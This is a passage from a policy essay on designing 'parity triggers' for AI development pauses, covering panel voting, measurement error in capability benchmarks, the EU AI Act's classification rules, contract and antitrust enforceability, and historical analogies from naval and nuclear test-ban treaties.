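The median is the safest choice. It is 55 percent here and, with five members, always gives the same answer as a majority vote at the same bar. Making a low estimate even lower does not move it. The median also does not reflect how confident the expert at 90 percent is, even if that expert has noticed something the others missed. Members could reduce this problem by writing down their estimates separately, explaining them to one another, and then giving final ones. Using the median also gives the fifth member great influence. If the leader had named the two most doubtful experts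 and the rival the two most confident, the fifth member, at 55 percent, would decide the case, so the choice of that person deserves the most care.

### Deadlines and published reasons

A panel set up from scratch will be too slow if the lead is short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, more than twice as long as the seven-week lead in the first section's example. Giving a panel too little time is also a problem. According to Mother Jones, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total.

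A standing panel with evaluators already inside both companies could work faster. With a seven-week lead, for example, the clause might allow two weeks for new tests and one for the ruling, leaving the parties four weeks to act. The clause also needs to say what happens if the panel misses its deadline. A short extension is reasonable if the panel is at fault. If one party caused the delay by withholding access, the panel should rule on the evidence it has and draw conclusions against that party, since otherwise a company could gain time by obstructing the work.

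Companies have been reluctant to let evaluators publish freely, as OpenAI's control over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Anthropic's newer terms with METR are less restrictive. CNA reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly. Apollo Research can explain the limits of its access at OpenAI, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a parity ruling could depend on such a model.

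The panel should publish its answer, each member's final estimate, the evidence they used and any dissent. It should also mark where its conclusions depend on information the public cannot see, as METR tries to do. If the panel must withhold a result about an unreleased model, both parties' representatives should be able to examine it under secrecy rules. Otherwise, the side that has to stop would be taking the most important evidence on trust.

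## Setting the margin for error and replacing outdated measures

A panel will usually start from a measured gap between leader and rival, and every measurement contains some error. That error can lead to a false alarm, in which the trigger fires when the rival has not caught up, or a missed trigger, in which it fires late or not at all when the rival has. A drafter can make either mistake rarer, but doing so usually makes the other more common.

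### Who pays for each mistake

| | False alarm | Missed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Activating trigger | Both parties stop too early. The leader loses progress, and the rival has to stay behind. | Both parties race on past parity, and the public bears the added risk. |
| Releasing trigger | The leader resumes while it still has a lead to spend. It gains commercially, and the public loses time for safety work. | The leader stays paused while the rival overtakes it. The public also loses if the rival is less careful. |

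The leader therefore wants strong proof of parity before an activating trigger makes it stop, but very little proof before a releasing trigger lets it resume development.

A mistaken pause is also easier to undo than a mistaken resumption. The parties can end the pause after a better test, having lost some weeks of work, but a developer that resumes cannot unlearn what it discovers. This is a reason to tolerate more false alarms under an activating trigger than under a releasing one, unless the lead is so short that the leader would lose all of it through a missed release.

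### An illustration with a five-point gap

Suppose the true gap is 5 index points, the clause defines parity as a measured gap of 3 points or less, and the standard error of the measured gap (the typical size of a measurement error) is 2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of measurements fall within one standard error of the true gap.

A reading of 3 is one standard error below the true gap. About 16 percent of readings fall at least that far below, so a trigger based on a single reading fires falsely about that often.

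Monthly tests create twelve chances a year for a false alarm. If the readings are independent, the chance that all twelve avoid one is 0.841^12, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 87 percent.

The clause could instead require two readings in a row at or below 3 points. Let *a*ₙ be the chance of getting through *n* months without a false alarm. Either the latest reading is above 3, or it is at or below 3 but the one before it was above. This gives

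*a*ₙ = 0.841 *a*ₙ₋₁ + (0.159 × 0.841) *a*ₙ₋₂

With *a*₀ = *a*₁ = 1, the result for twelve months is 0.78, so the chance of a false alarm during the year falls to about 22 percent.

The second reading also makes the trigger slower to detect real parity. The table compares four rules, again assuming that readings are independent. In the last column, the rival has closed the true gap to 1 point.

| Rule | False alarm within a year (true gap 5) | Fires within two months (true gap 1) |
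|---|---|---|
| One reading of 3 or less | 87% | 97% |
| Two in a row of 3 or less | 22% | 71% |
| One reading of 1 or less | 24% | 75% |
| Two in a row of 3 or less, or one of 0 or less | 27% | 81% |

Lowering the trigger to 1 point works about as well as requiring a second reading. The combined rule in the last row detects parity more often but raises a few more false alarms, because it triggers as soon as the rival appears to have caught up.

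A standard error of 2 points is realistic for today's models. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 imply standard errors of about 2.0 and 1.5 points. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.0² + 1.5²), or 2.5 points.

Shorter tests can have much larger errors. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests saving money by running 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For a model that solves half the tasks, this raises the standard error from about 2 percentage points to about 7. The gap between two such models would have a standard error of up to 10 points. The shorter test may be good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but its results under a five-point parity rule would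 be close to chance.

### Why a second reading may not help

Two models tested on the same benchmark share some of their measurement error. For example, faulty questions that no model can answer lower both scores, so much of that error cancels out in the gap between them. If the errors for Fable 5 and Kimi K3 had a correlation of 0.4, the standard error of their gap would drop from 2.5 points to about 2.

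Errors can also persist from month to month. If the questions happen to suit the rival's model, they will suit it again if the tester reuses them next month. In the illustration, two particular readings both give a false alarm 2.5 percent of the time if their errors are independent, 6 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 16 percent if the error is identical every month. In that last case, requiring a second reading does not prevent any false alarms. Even then, lowering the trigger to 1 point would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 2 percent.

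A test to confirm parity needs fresh questions from a private pool, and preferably a different set of tasks. The parties can also find out how large the errors are before a pause depends on the results. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments could set up verification for a slowdown without enforcing anything at first. Six months of parity tests that don't oblige anyone to pause would show how much the measured gap changes when neither side has a new model, but they wouldn't reveal an error that stays the same.

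### What an extra month costs

If the rival is closing the gap by 1 point a month, waiting a month for a second reading uses up a third of a 3-point margin. In the first section's example, where the leader had paused and the rival was gaining 3 points a month, the same wait would use up the whole margin.

One remedy is to run the two tests within the same two weeks, on different questions. Another is to set the trigger earlier, by as much as the rival can gain before the ruling. If confirmation takes four weeks and the ruling another three, a rival gaining 3 points a month narrows the gap by about 5 points in that time. A leader that needs to be free when its lead is down to 3 points would need the trigger set at 8.

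How much doubt the clause allows matters even more. In his model of pacing, Gan treats a promise as a guarantee only if it holds at every value the regulator cannot rule out. To guarantee that the leader never remains paused at parity, the clause must release it as soon as the tests cannot rule out parity. With a standard error of 2 points and 95 percent confidence, that happens at a measured gap of 6.3 points. To guarantee that the leader stays paused while it has a real lead, the clause must require proof of parity, which means a measured gap of −0.3 points, with the rival apparently ahead. No single threshold can satisfy both guarantees, so the parties have to choose who bears the risk of error or make the tests more precise.

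### Keeping the measure current

Even a well-chosen margin stops working when the test becomes too easy. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating the tests, thresholds, reference models and instructions every six months. To calculate their example index, the tester writes each of four benchmark scores as a fraction, multiplies it by a weight, adds the four results and subtracts 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for difficult science questions (GPQA-diamond), 2.60 for general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for programming (HumanEval).

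The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that accounts for most of the variation among models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, scores 0.99. A model that scores higher would count as highly capable. This index can saturate too, because perfect marks on all four tests give only 4.90.

A clause can schedule reviews so that everyone knows when the rules might change. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben et al.) recommends reviewing the EU's compute threshold twice a year. It also discusses emergency changes after a breakthrough and a minimum period between changes. But developers may time their work around fixed review dates or reveal information selectively to influence the result. Six months between reviews can also be too long. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 1.5 percent to more than 60 percent in about three months.

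The clause should therefore also replace a test automatically when scores pass a stated ceiling. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three most capable models score within 1 percentage point of the maximum. That is too late for a parity clause. When Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated, the best score was 97.6 percent, so the test would have stayed in use under their rule. A ceiling of 90 percent for the best model would leave more room to measure the gap.

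During an overlap period, the tester runs both sides' models on the old and new tests to convert the old margin to the new scale. Suppose a group of models spans 20 points on the old test and 25 on the new one. A three-point margin then becomes 3 × 25/20, or 3.75 points. But if the old test is nearly saturated and the same models span only 10 points on it, the calculation gives 7.5 points, which doubles the margin and makes parity easier to reach. The overlap should therefore start well before the old test nears saturation, perhaps when the best model scores 80 percent.

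Finally, the parties need a default in case they cannot agree on a replacement test. Keeping the old test is a poor default because a saturated test makes the gap look small. A leader that wanted to resume development under a releasing trigger could get its way by blocking every new test, as could a party that wanted a pause under an activating trigger. It is safer to sign a ranked list of reserve tests at the outset and let the panel choose a test if the list runs out.

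### The EU AI Act as a working hybrid

The EU's AI Act combines a fixed numerical threshold with expert judgment and provides a way to revise the threshold. The Act classifies general-purpose models and does not require a pause, but its test resembles a parity test. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A model with these capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

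The classification rule in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. The criteria include the size or quality of the dataset, the number of parameters and the number of registered users, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*.

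The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), that argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the classification stands. A provider whose model the Commission designated on other criteria can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

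A scientific panel of independent experts can also start the process. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a reasoned "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk at Union level. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 members, so 31 votes would be enough. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to.

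In this design, rebuttal corrects false alarms, when a model used a lot of compute but is not especially capable, and designation and alerts correct missed triggers, when an efficient model stays below the threshold. A parity clause can copy this by letting test results create a presumption that either party may contest. Such flexibility is practical because, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, the two ways of estimating a model's training compute can differ by a factor of two. An estimate of 7 × 10^24 FLOP therefore does not prove that the true figure is below 10^25.

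A drafter should not copy everything in the Act. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks but sets the Commission no deadline for answering its arguments. The Act's flexibility also makes classification less predictable. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act does not resolve the uncertainty about systemic risk but turns it into a flexible legal category. A panel that can override the tests in either direction would leave the parties to a pause with some of the same uncertainty. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Commission, proposes adding safety benchmarks to capability triggers as a second condition. That would tie the classification more closely to danger but give the parties another set of tests to argue about.

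Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it sets no date. The text as consolidated on 27 July 2026 still contains the original figure of 10^25. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10^26 because the original would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They estimated that training compute grows four to five times a year. A threshold that grew at that rate from the Act's entry into force in August 2024 would have reached 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^26 two years later. But more efficient training lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. No single adjustment can therefore both hold capability constant and keep the number of covered models manageable.

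The Commission has only just begun to enforce these rules, as its powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. These requests do not classify any model, so they do not show how the Commission would treat a rebuttal.

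### A sample clause

The clause below is an activating trigger between two governments, and its articles follow the eight choices in the first section. It assumes a five-member panel like the one described in the previous section. The three annexes would contain the current tests, a ranked list of reserve tests and the safety conditions for ending a pause.

1. The United States and China each bind every AI developer that has its headquarters in their territory or that a company there controls.
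2. The tester compares the most capable model from each country, whoever built it and whether or not the developer has released it.
3. Each month, the tester runs both models on the private tests in Annex A, with the same harness and spending limit, and calculates the gap with the archived edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index. When either model scores above 80 percent on a test, the tester adds the next reserve test from Annex B. When either scores above 90 percent, the reserve test replaces the old one. If Annex B runs out and the parties do not agree on a successor within 30 days, the panel chooses one. Existing duties continue until then.
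4. The tests show parity if the gap is 3 points or less in two consecutive months, on different questions, or zero or less in one month.
5. Each party gives the tester and the panel equal access to its models, training records and staff. If a party refuses, the panel may presume parity.
6. If the tests show parity, the panel finds parity unless a party proves otherwise. The panel may also find parity on other evidence if the median of its members' estimates is above 50 percent.
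7. A party has 7 days after the last test to object, and the panel rules within 21 days of that test. If the panel does not rule in time, the test result stands.
8. Within 7 days of a finding of parity, both parties stop every training run above 10^25 FLOP and all use of unreleased models in AI research. They may continue to serve released models and to do safety research. The pause ends when the panel finds that both parties meet the conditions in Annex C, or after 12 months unless both renew it.

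After the first reading at parity, the parties could need about two months to stop: a month for the second test, up to three weeks for the ruling and one week to comply. If the rival is closing the gap by 1 point a month, a 3-point gap would shrink to about 1 point in that time.

A version of the trigger that releases the leader from a pause would need to apply only to the leader and count any rival that could overtake it, including developers of open-weight models. A rival's refusal to allow tests could not count as parity, since that would end the pause without evidence that the rival had caught up. The two readings should also be taken closer together, because a paused leader loses ground faster.

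### Testing the clause on July to September 2026

The public record for these three months cannot satisfy the clause, because nobody ran monthly private tests on unreleased models from both countries, but it can show what a panel would have found with the evidence available. At the ECI's recent pace of 15 points a year, the clause's three-point margin equals a lag of 2.4 months. The last column shows the result for an alternative margin of 6 points, or 4.8 months.

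| Evidence | Result | Parity at 3 points? | Parity at 6 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI at the start of September, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 5.2 points, or about 4 months | No | Yes |
| CAISI, July, GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months | No | No |
| CAISI, July, GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months | No | Yes |
| UK AISI, July, two Chinese models, cyber | 4 to 7 months | No | Unclear |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July, Kimi K3, cyber | Well below the frontier; no lag given | Probably not | Unclear |
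| AI Futures Project, August, general capability | 4 to 8 months | No | Unclear |
| METR's time horizons | No Chinese model from 2026 | No reading | No reading |
| Training compute | No confirmed figures for the leading closed models | No reading | No reading |

Whether the measures agree depends on the margin for error. With a strict margin of 3 points, every measure that gives a lag indicates that both countries could have continued. With 6 points, the index and CAISI's cyber result would have shown parity, but CAISI's overall result would not.

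With a standard error of 2.5 points and no prior reason to favour any particular gap, a measured gap of 5.2 points implies about a 19 percent chance that the true gap fell within the 3-point margin, which is below the panel's 50 percent threshold. The chance that it fell within the looser 6-point margin is about 63 percent, so the panel could have found parity under that margin on this evidence alone.

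Unreleased models could have changed the result. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and must have had some version of it earlier, and a Chinese developer may also have had a stronger unreleased model. Only the equal access required by Article 5 would resolve this.

The choice of rivals matters just as much. If the clause had compared Anthropic's Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which were 0.8 points apart in September, the index would have indicated parity at either margin, despite Fable 5's large lead on programming tasks.

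Under the releasing version, the timing of the leader's release from the pause would have depended mainly on how fast the rival advanced. Suppose the United States had paused on 1 September with a lead of 5.2 points. If China continued to gain 15 points a year, the gap would reach 3 points in late October. At the slower pace implied by the AI Futures Project's one-year catch-up time, the gap would not reach 3 points until early February.

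## Whether a parity trigger can be binding

A clause can have numbers, deadlines and a panel, like the sample in the previous section, and still not bind anyone. "Binding" can mean three things. A clause is legally binding if a court or treaty body could find that a party had broken it. It is binding in practice if each party expects the others to comply. It is binding over time if a party cannot simply rewrite the text when its duty becomes inconvenient.

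A text can meet one of these standards and fail another. Six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the document carries no legal weight, although President Trump called it "morally binding". No court could find a breach, but the companies signed in public alongside their rivals, which may lead each to expect some compliance from the rest, and none can edit the text alone. A statute is legally binding, but it gives companies less reason to expect compliance from each other if they think nobody will enforce it.

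### Terms a court can apply

American contract law requires reasonably certain terms. Under Section 33 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of that law by the American Law Institute, a court must be able to tell from the terms whether someone has broken the contract and what remedy to give.

Suppose two companies agree that the leader will pause while it has a "significant lead". A judge could look at their negotiations to work out what they meant. If one company had talked of two months and the other of a year, the judge might find that they had never agreed on anything enforceable. Defining the trigger as a lead of more than 3 points on an archived edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids that problem.

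Finding a remedy for a breach is harder. If the leader trains through a pause, its rival loses some competitive position, but nobody can say how many sales it lost as a result. The public may have lost much more, and it is not a party to the contract. A court could order the leader to stop, but a seven-week lead might be gone before the hearing. The companies could agree on a daily payment in advance, but American courts enforce such payments only as a reasonable estimate of the loss, not as punishment.

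Courts are more accommodating when the parties have named someone to settle a fact. In *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878), the army paid a contractor by distance for hauling supplies, and the contract let an army quartermaster fix the distances. His distances were shorter than the road the wagons usually took. The Supreme Court upheld them, even though he worked for the side that had to pay, because the contractor could not show fraud, or a mistake so gross that it implied bad faith or a failure to use honest judgment. Courts will generally hold parties to the decisions of the person they chose, even if that person is biased, so a party that accepts a poor panel should not count on a judge to overturn the panel's findings.

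English courts take a similar approach. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (decided in 1989, reported in 1992), the Court of Appeal refused to reopen an accountants' determination of a company's sales. It would have reopened the determination if the accountants had materially departed from their instructions, for example by valuing shares in the wrong company. Under a parity clause, a court would therefore probably set aside a ruling if the tester used the wrong harness, because the tester would not have done what the contract required, but probably not if the tester gave a suspicious score too much weight.

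The contract should also specify whether it appoints experts or arbitrators. Delaware's courts distinguish an expert, who settles a defined question of fact, from an arbitrator, who can also decide legal claims and order a remedy. An expert can decide whether the gap is below 3 points, but a panel appointed only as experts might have no power to decide whether a company wrongly refused access to its training records, which is closer to a legal claim.

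### What anyone can enforce in a company's own policy

A voluntary policy usually isn't a contract, because the company hasn't promised anything to a particular person in return for something. A competitor or worried citizen therefore generally cannot sue the company for failing to pause.

Outsiders can sometimes act if the company misleads them. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements that affected their decisions. Such a case would be fairly simple if a company said it had stopped training when it had not. It would be much harder under wording like that in Anthropic's appendix, where the delay lasts until the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The plaintiff would have to show what the company's leaders really believed.

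California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, goes further by requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A parity clause in that framework could therefore gain legal force. However, the developer can revise the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and $1 million is little to a company with billions in revenue. To bind itself over time, a developer would have to give a veto over amendments to someone else, such as a separate trust or the other party to a contract.

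### How antitrust exposure depends on the design

Antitrust law is another obstacle to a contract between rival developers, because courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that it forbids. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Judges assess most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including bare agreements among competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering the justification.

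A pause takes the form of an agreement to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that the legal risk depends on the agreement's design. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme. The last column below applies that analysis to parity triggers.

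| Design | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | Corresponding parity trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Little, because there is no agreement | A releasing trigger in one company's policy |
| Developers contract with one another | Considerable; a court could find it illegal per se | An activating trigger between companies |
| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor | More defensible, but one company's result still stops another | The auditor tells each company when to stop |
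| A law requires the pause | None from complying with the law | A treaty clause that each country enacts as domestic law |

Having an outsider decide whether the trigger has been met helps somewhat. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests, with no room for discretion, could support an argument for the rule of reason. But the tests in that scheme are for dangerous capabilities, so a failed test is itself a safety reason to stop. A parity test shows only that a competitor has caught up. Two companies that agreed to stop competing just when competition was closest would struggle to present this as a safety measure, however objective the score. They would do better to require both parity and a failed safety test.

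Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead allows that a court might be more receptive to a defence based on catastrophic AI risks, since they fall mostly on people outside any transaction, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused.

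Commitments, notices, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead points out that they also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Terms certain enough to satisfy section 33 therefore also give an antitrust plaintiff useful evidence.

The law firm Holland & Knight says a court would see an agreement to slow capability development together very differently from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The firm also describes capability checkpoints, under which a model that shows a given capability must pass agreed safety tests before its developer continues. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who similarly thinks the companies should have stressed shared safety protocols and treated slower releases as a by-product. David Lawrence,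 a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects them as ancillary restraints, meaning limits that support a legitimate joint project.

That argument covers only limits the project needs. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A parity trigger is hard to present as a by-product of a project, because it is meant to change the pace of development when a rival catches up.

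A lawsuit may not require a written contract. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their allegation that the companies agreed to a slowdown largely through public statements on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, which does not settle whether there was an agreement. If several companies published matching parity policies, each conditional on the others' progress, plaintiffs could make a similar claim.

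U.S. antitrust officials have been more willing to talk with AI developers than to offer them legal protection. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division invited frontier developers to bring their concerns to him and alluded to a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats. Mondaq notes that this policy does not necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate on the pace of development. Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the department responds to a company's plan before the company carries it out.

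In the White House accord, the companies also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this could work as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. That seems optimistic for a pause, because the accord has no legal weight and federal leniency would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. A statute would be much safer for the companies, and it would also prevent them from cancelling the pause by mutual consent.

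### Two escalator clauses in the 1936 naval treaty

Governments do not have this antitrust problem with one another, and they have tried clauses that depend on a rival's strength. The Second London Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936 after Japan had walked out of the conference, limited their warships but let the limits rise if other powers exceeded them. These provisions, which contemporaries called escalator clauses, resemble releasing triggers because a rival's conduct loosened the limits on the parties.

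The gun rule was the simpler of the two. Article 4, in the National Library of New Zealand's copy, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. But the gun limit would hold only if every party to the Washington treaty of 1922 agreed to it by 1 April 1937. If Japan or Italy still refused, the limit would rise to 16 inches, according to Military Wiki.

Japan refused, and in *Naval Big Gun Problem*, a British Paramount News newsreel from April 1937, a retired naval officer explained why this might lead to an arms race. The Americans had designed their new battleships so that they could switch guns, and that summer they chose 16-inch ones. By then, according to Navy General Board, Britain had laid down two ships with 14-inch guns under its 1936 programme. The clause worked as written, but Britain had to commit to a design before it knew the answer and ended up with the smaller guns.

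The limit on tonnage depended on a much harder question, whether another country had authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the treaty's limits. If one had, Article 25 let the parties exceed the tonnage limit. By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building such ships, and the three governments asked it for assurances. ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II* records that on 12 February Japan refused to reveal its building plans. Japan objected that other countries had rejected its reasonable wishes on disarmament and that it was party to no fair treaty.

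The three governments treated the refusal as confirmation of the reports. *Details Refused*, a contemporary press report on Papers Past, suggests that Washington consulted London and Paris largely to show a united front and keep the dispute from looking like a private race with Japan. The three governments then gave notice that they were invoking the clause. Japan did not intend to reply, according to the Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938). On 30 June the three signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons (Office of the Historian, *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*). Britain said it would stay at 40,000 for the time being.

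They had guessed correctly that Japan was exceeding the limit, but they underestimated by how much. The battleship Yamato, which Japan had laid down in November 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. A rival's refusal to disclose can justify presuming that it has passed a limit, but it doesn't show by how much.

The gun clause depended on a date and a missing agreement, which everyone could see. The tonnage clause depended on what was happening inside Japanese shipyards, and took almost five months from the first request to the new limit. That delay was tolerable because a battleship took years to build, but in AI a lead of a few months could disappear before the parties finished consulting. A capability score also lacks the fixed meaning that tons and inches have in every navy. The escalator clauses allowed more building and never required anyone to stop, so they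 provide no evidence about whether states would obey an activating trigger.

When Japan refused to answer, the parties raised the limit instead of abandoning limits altogether. A releasing trigger could usefully do the same if a rival outside the agreement refuses testing. The leader might regain permission for training runs up to a stated size, but stay bound by the rest of the pause until better evidence arrived. That way, a rival's secrecy would neither hold the leader back indefinitely nor release it completely.

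### The 150-kiloton limit and joint calibration

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Although the limit was clear, the two sides disputed for more than a decade whether the Soviet Union was complying with it.

American scientists estimated the yield of Soviet tests from distant seismic recordings. The size of the recorded wave, or magnitude *m*, rises with the logarithm of the yield *Y* in kilotons:

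*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the rock. Seismic waves fade less under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produces a larger signal. Suppose *b* is 0.75 and the Soviet site adds 0.3 to the magnitude. Without a correction, the Nevada formula would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a lawful 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 380 kilotons. American analysts knew they had to correct for this but disagreed about how much. In 1984 the Reagan administration declared that several Soviet tests were a likely violation, while many seismologists thought the signals were consistent with compliance.

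The treaty's drafters had foreseen the problem. A protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, along with geological data, to calibrate the estimates. But the exchange was to happen at ratification, and doubts about verification helped delay ratification until 1990, so the data that could have eased those doubts stayed secret.

In 1988 the two governments finally ran a Joint Verification Experiment. They exploded one device in Nevada in August and another in Kazakhstan in September, with scientists from both countries at each site. They recorded seismic waves and also placed a cable in the ground near each device. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. The scientists could then compare the seismic signal with a measurement taken close to the explosion. A new protocol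 in 1990 let each side take on-site measurements at larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December.

The parties to a parity clause should calibrate their tests before signing, or at least before any duty depends on the results. Both sides' testers could run the same few open-weight models on the same tasks and find out why their scores differ. This would reveal problems with harnesses, spending limits and grading without exposing either side's best model.

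It would not reveal true capability, though. A nuclear explosion releases a definite amount of energy, which scientists can measure in several ways. Two AI testers can agree on a score and still disagree about whether the test measures what matters, and they have no direct physical measurement to check it against. An explosion also happens at a particular moment, whereas a model's capability can change when someone gives it a new tool. Finally, the 150-kiloton limit applied to a country's own conduct, so a government could stay safely below it by choosing a smaller bomb, but no party to a parity clause controls how fast its rival improves.

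The two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. A parity agreement needs a similar distinction between a violation and an honest error. If a company's training run exceeds its limit by 2 percent because someone miscounted the chips, the other side should be able to demand an explanation but not to end the pause.

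The test ban was binding in practice before it took legal effect. Both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976, and neither abandoned it, despite the accusations. Precise wording helped by giving them a common number to argue about, but they could not settle the argument until they also agreed on how to measure.

### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people cooperate when they don't know exactly where a threshold lies. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they put students in groups of ten. Each student had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and could contribute any of them. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but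 neither was enforceable.

When the students knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Students still proposed ambitious targets, but they pledged less than the targets required and contributed less than they had pledged.

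The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the group has 149, a member who gives a €1 chip avoids a €15 loss. If every threshold from 100 to 200 is equally likely, a chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point. The contributor gains €0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 payment, which is less than the €1 the chip costs. The ten members together would gain €2, but each would prefer someone else to pay.

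A modest reduction in uncertainty can change the incentive. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, each chip in the range is worth €0.80 to its owner, which is less than it costs. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each chip is worth €1.55, which is more than it costs. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges and found that behaviour differed sharply on either side of the point where a chip's value equals its cost.

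These games don't show that a parity clause needs an exact number, because their threshold marks a disaster, not a contractual duty. The students lost €15 automatically when their group fell short, and nobody had to declare the loss or agree to enforce it. Under a parity clause, nothing happens when the gap falls from 3.1 points to 2.9 unless people act on it. Writing "3 points" into the clause doesn't establish where AI becomes dangerous, so it cannot create the incentive the students had.

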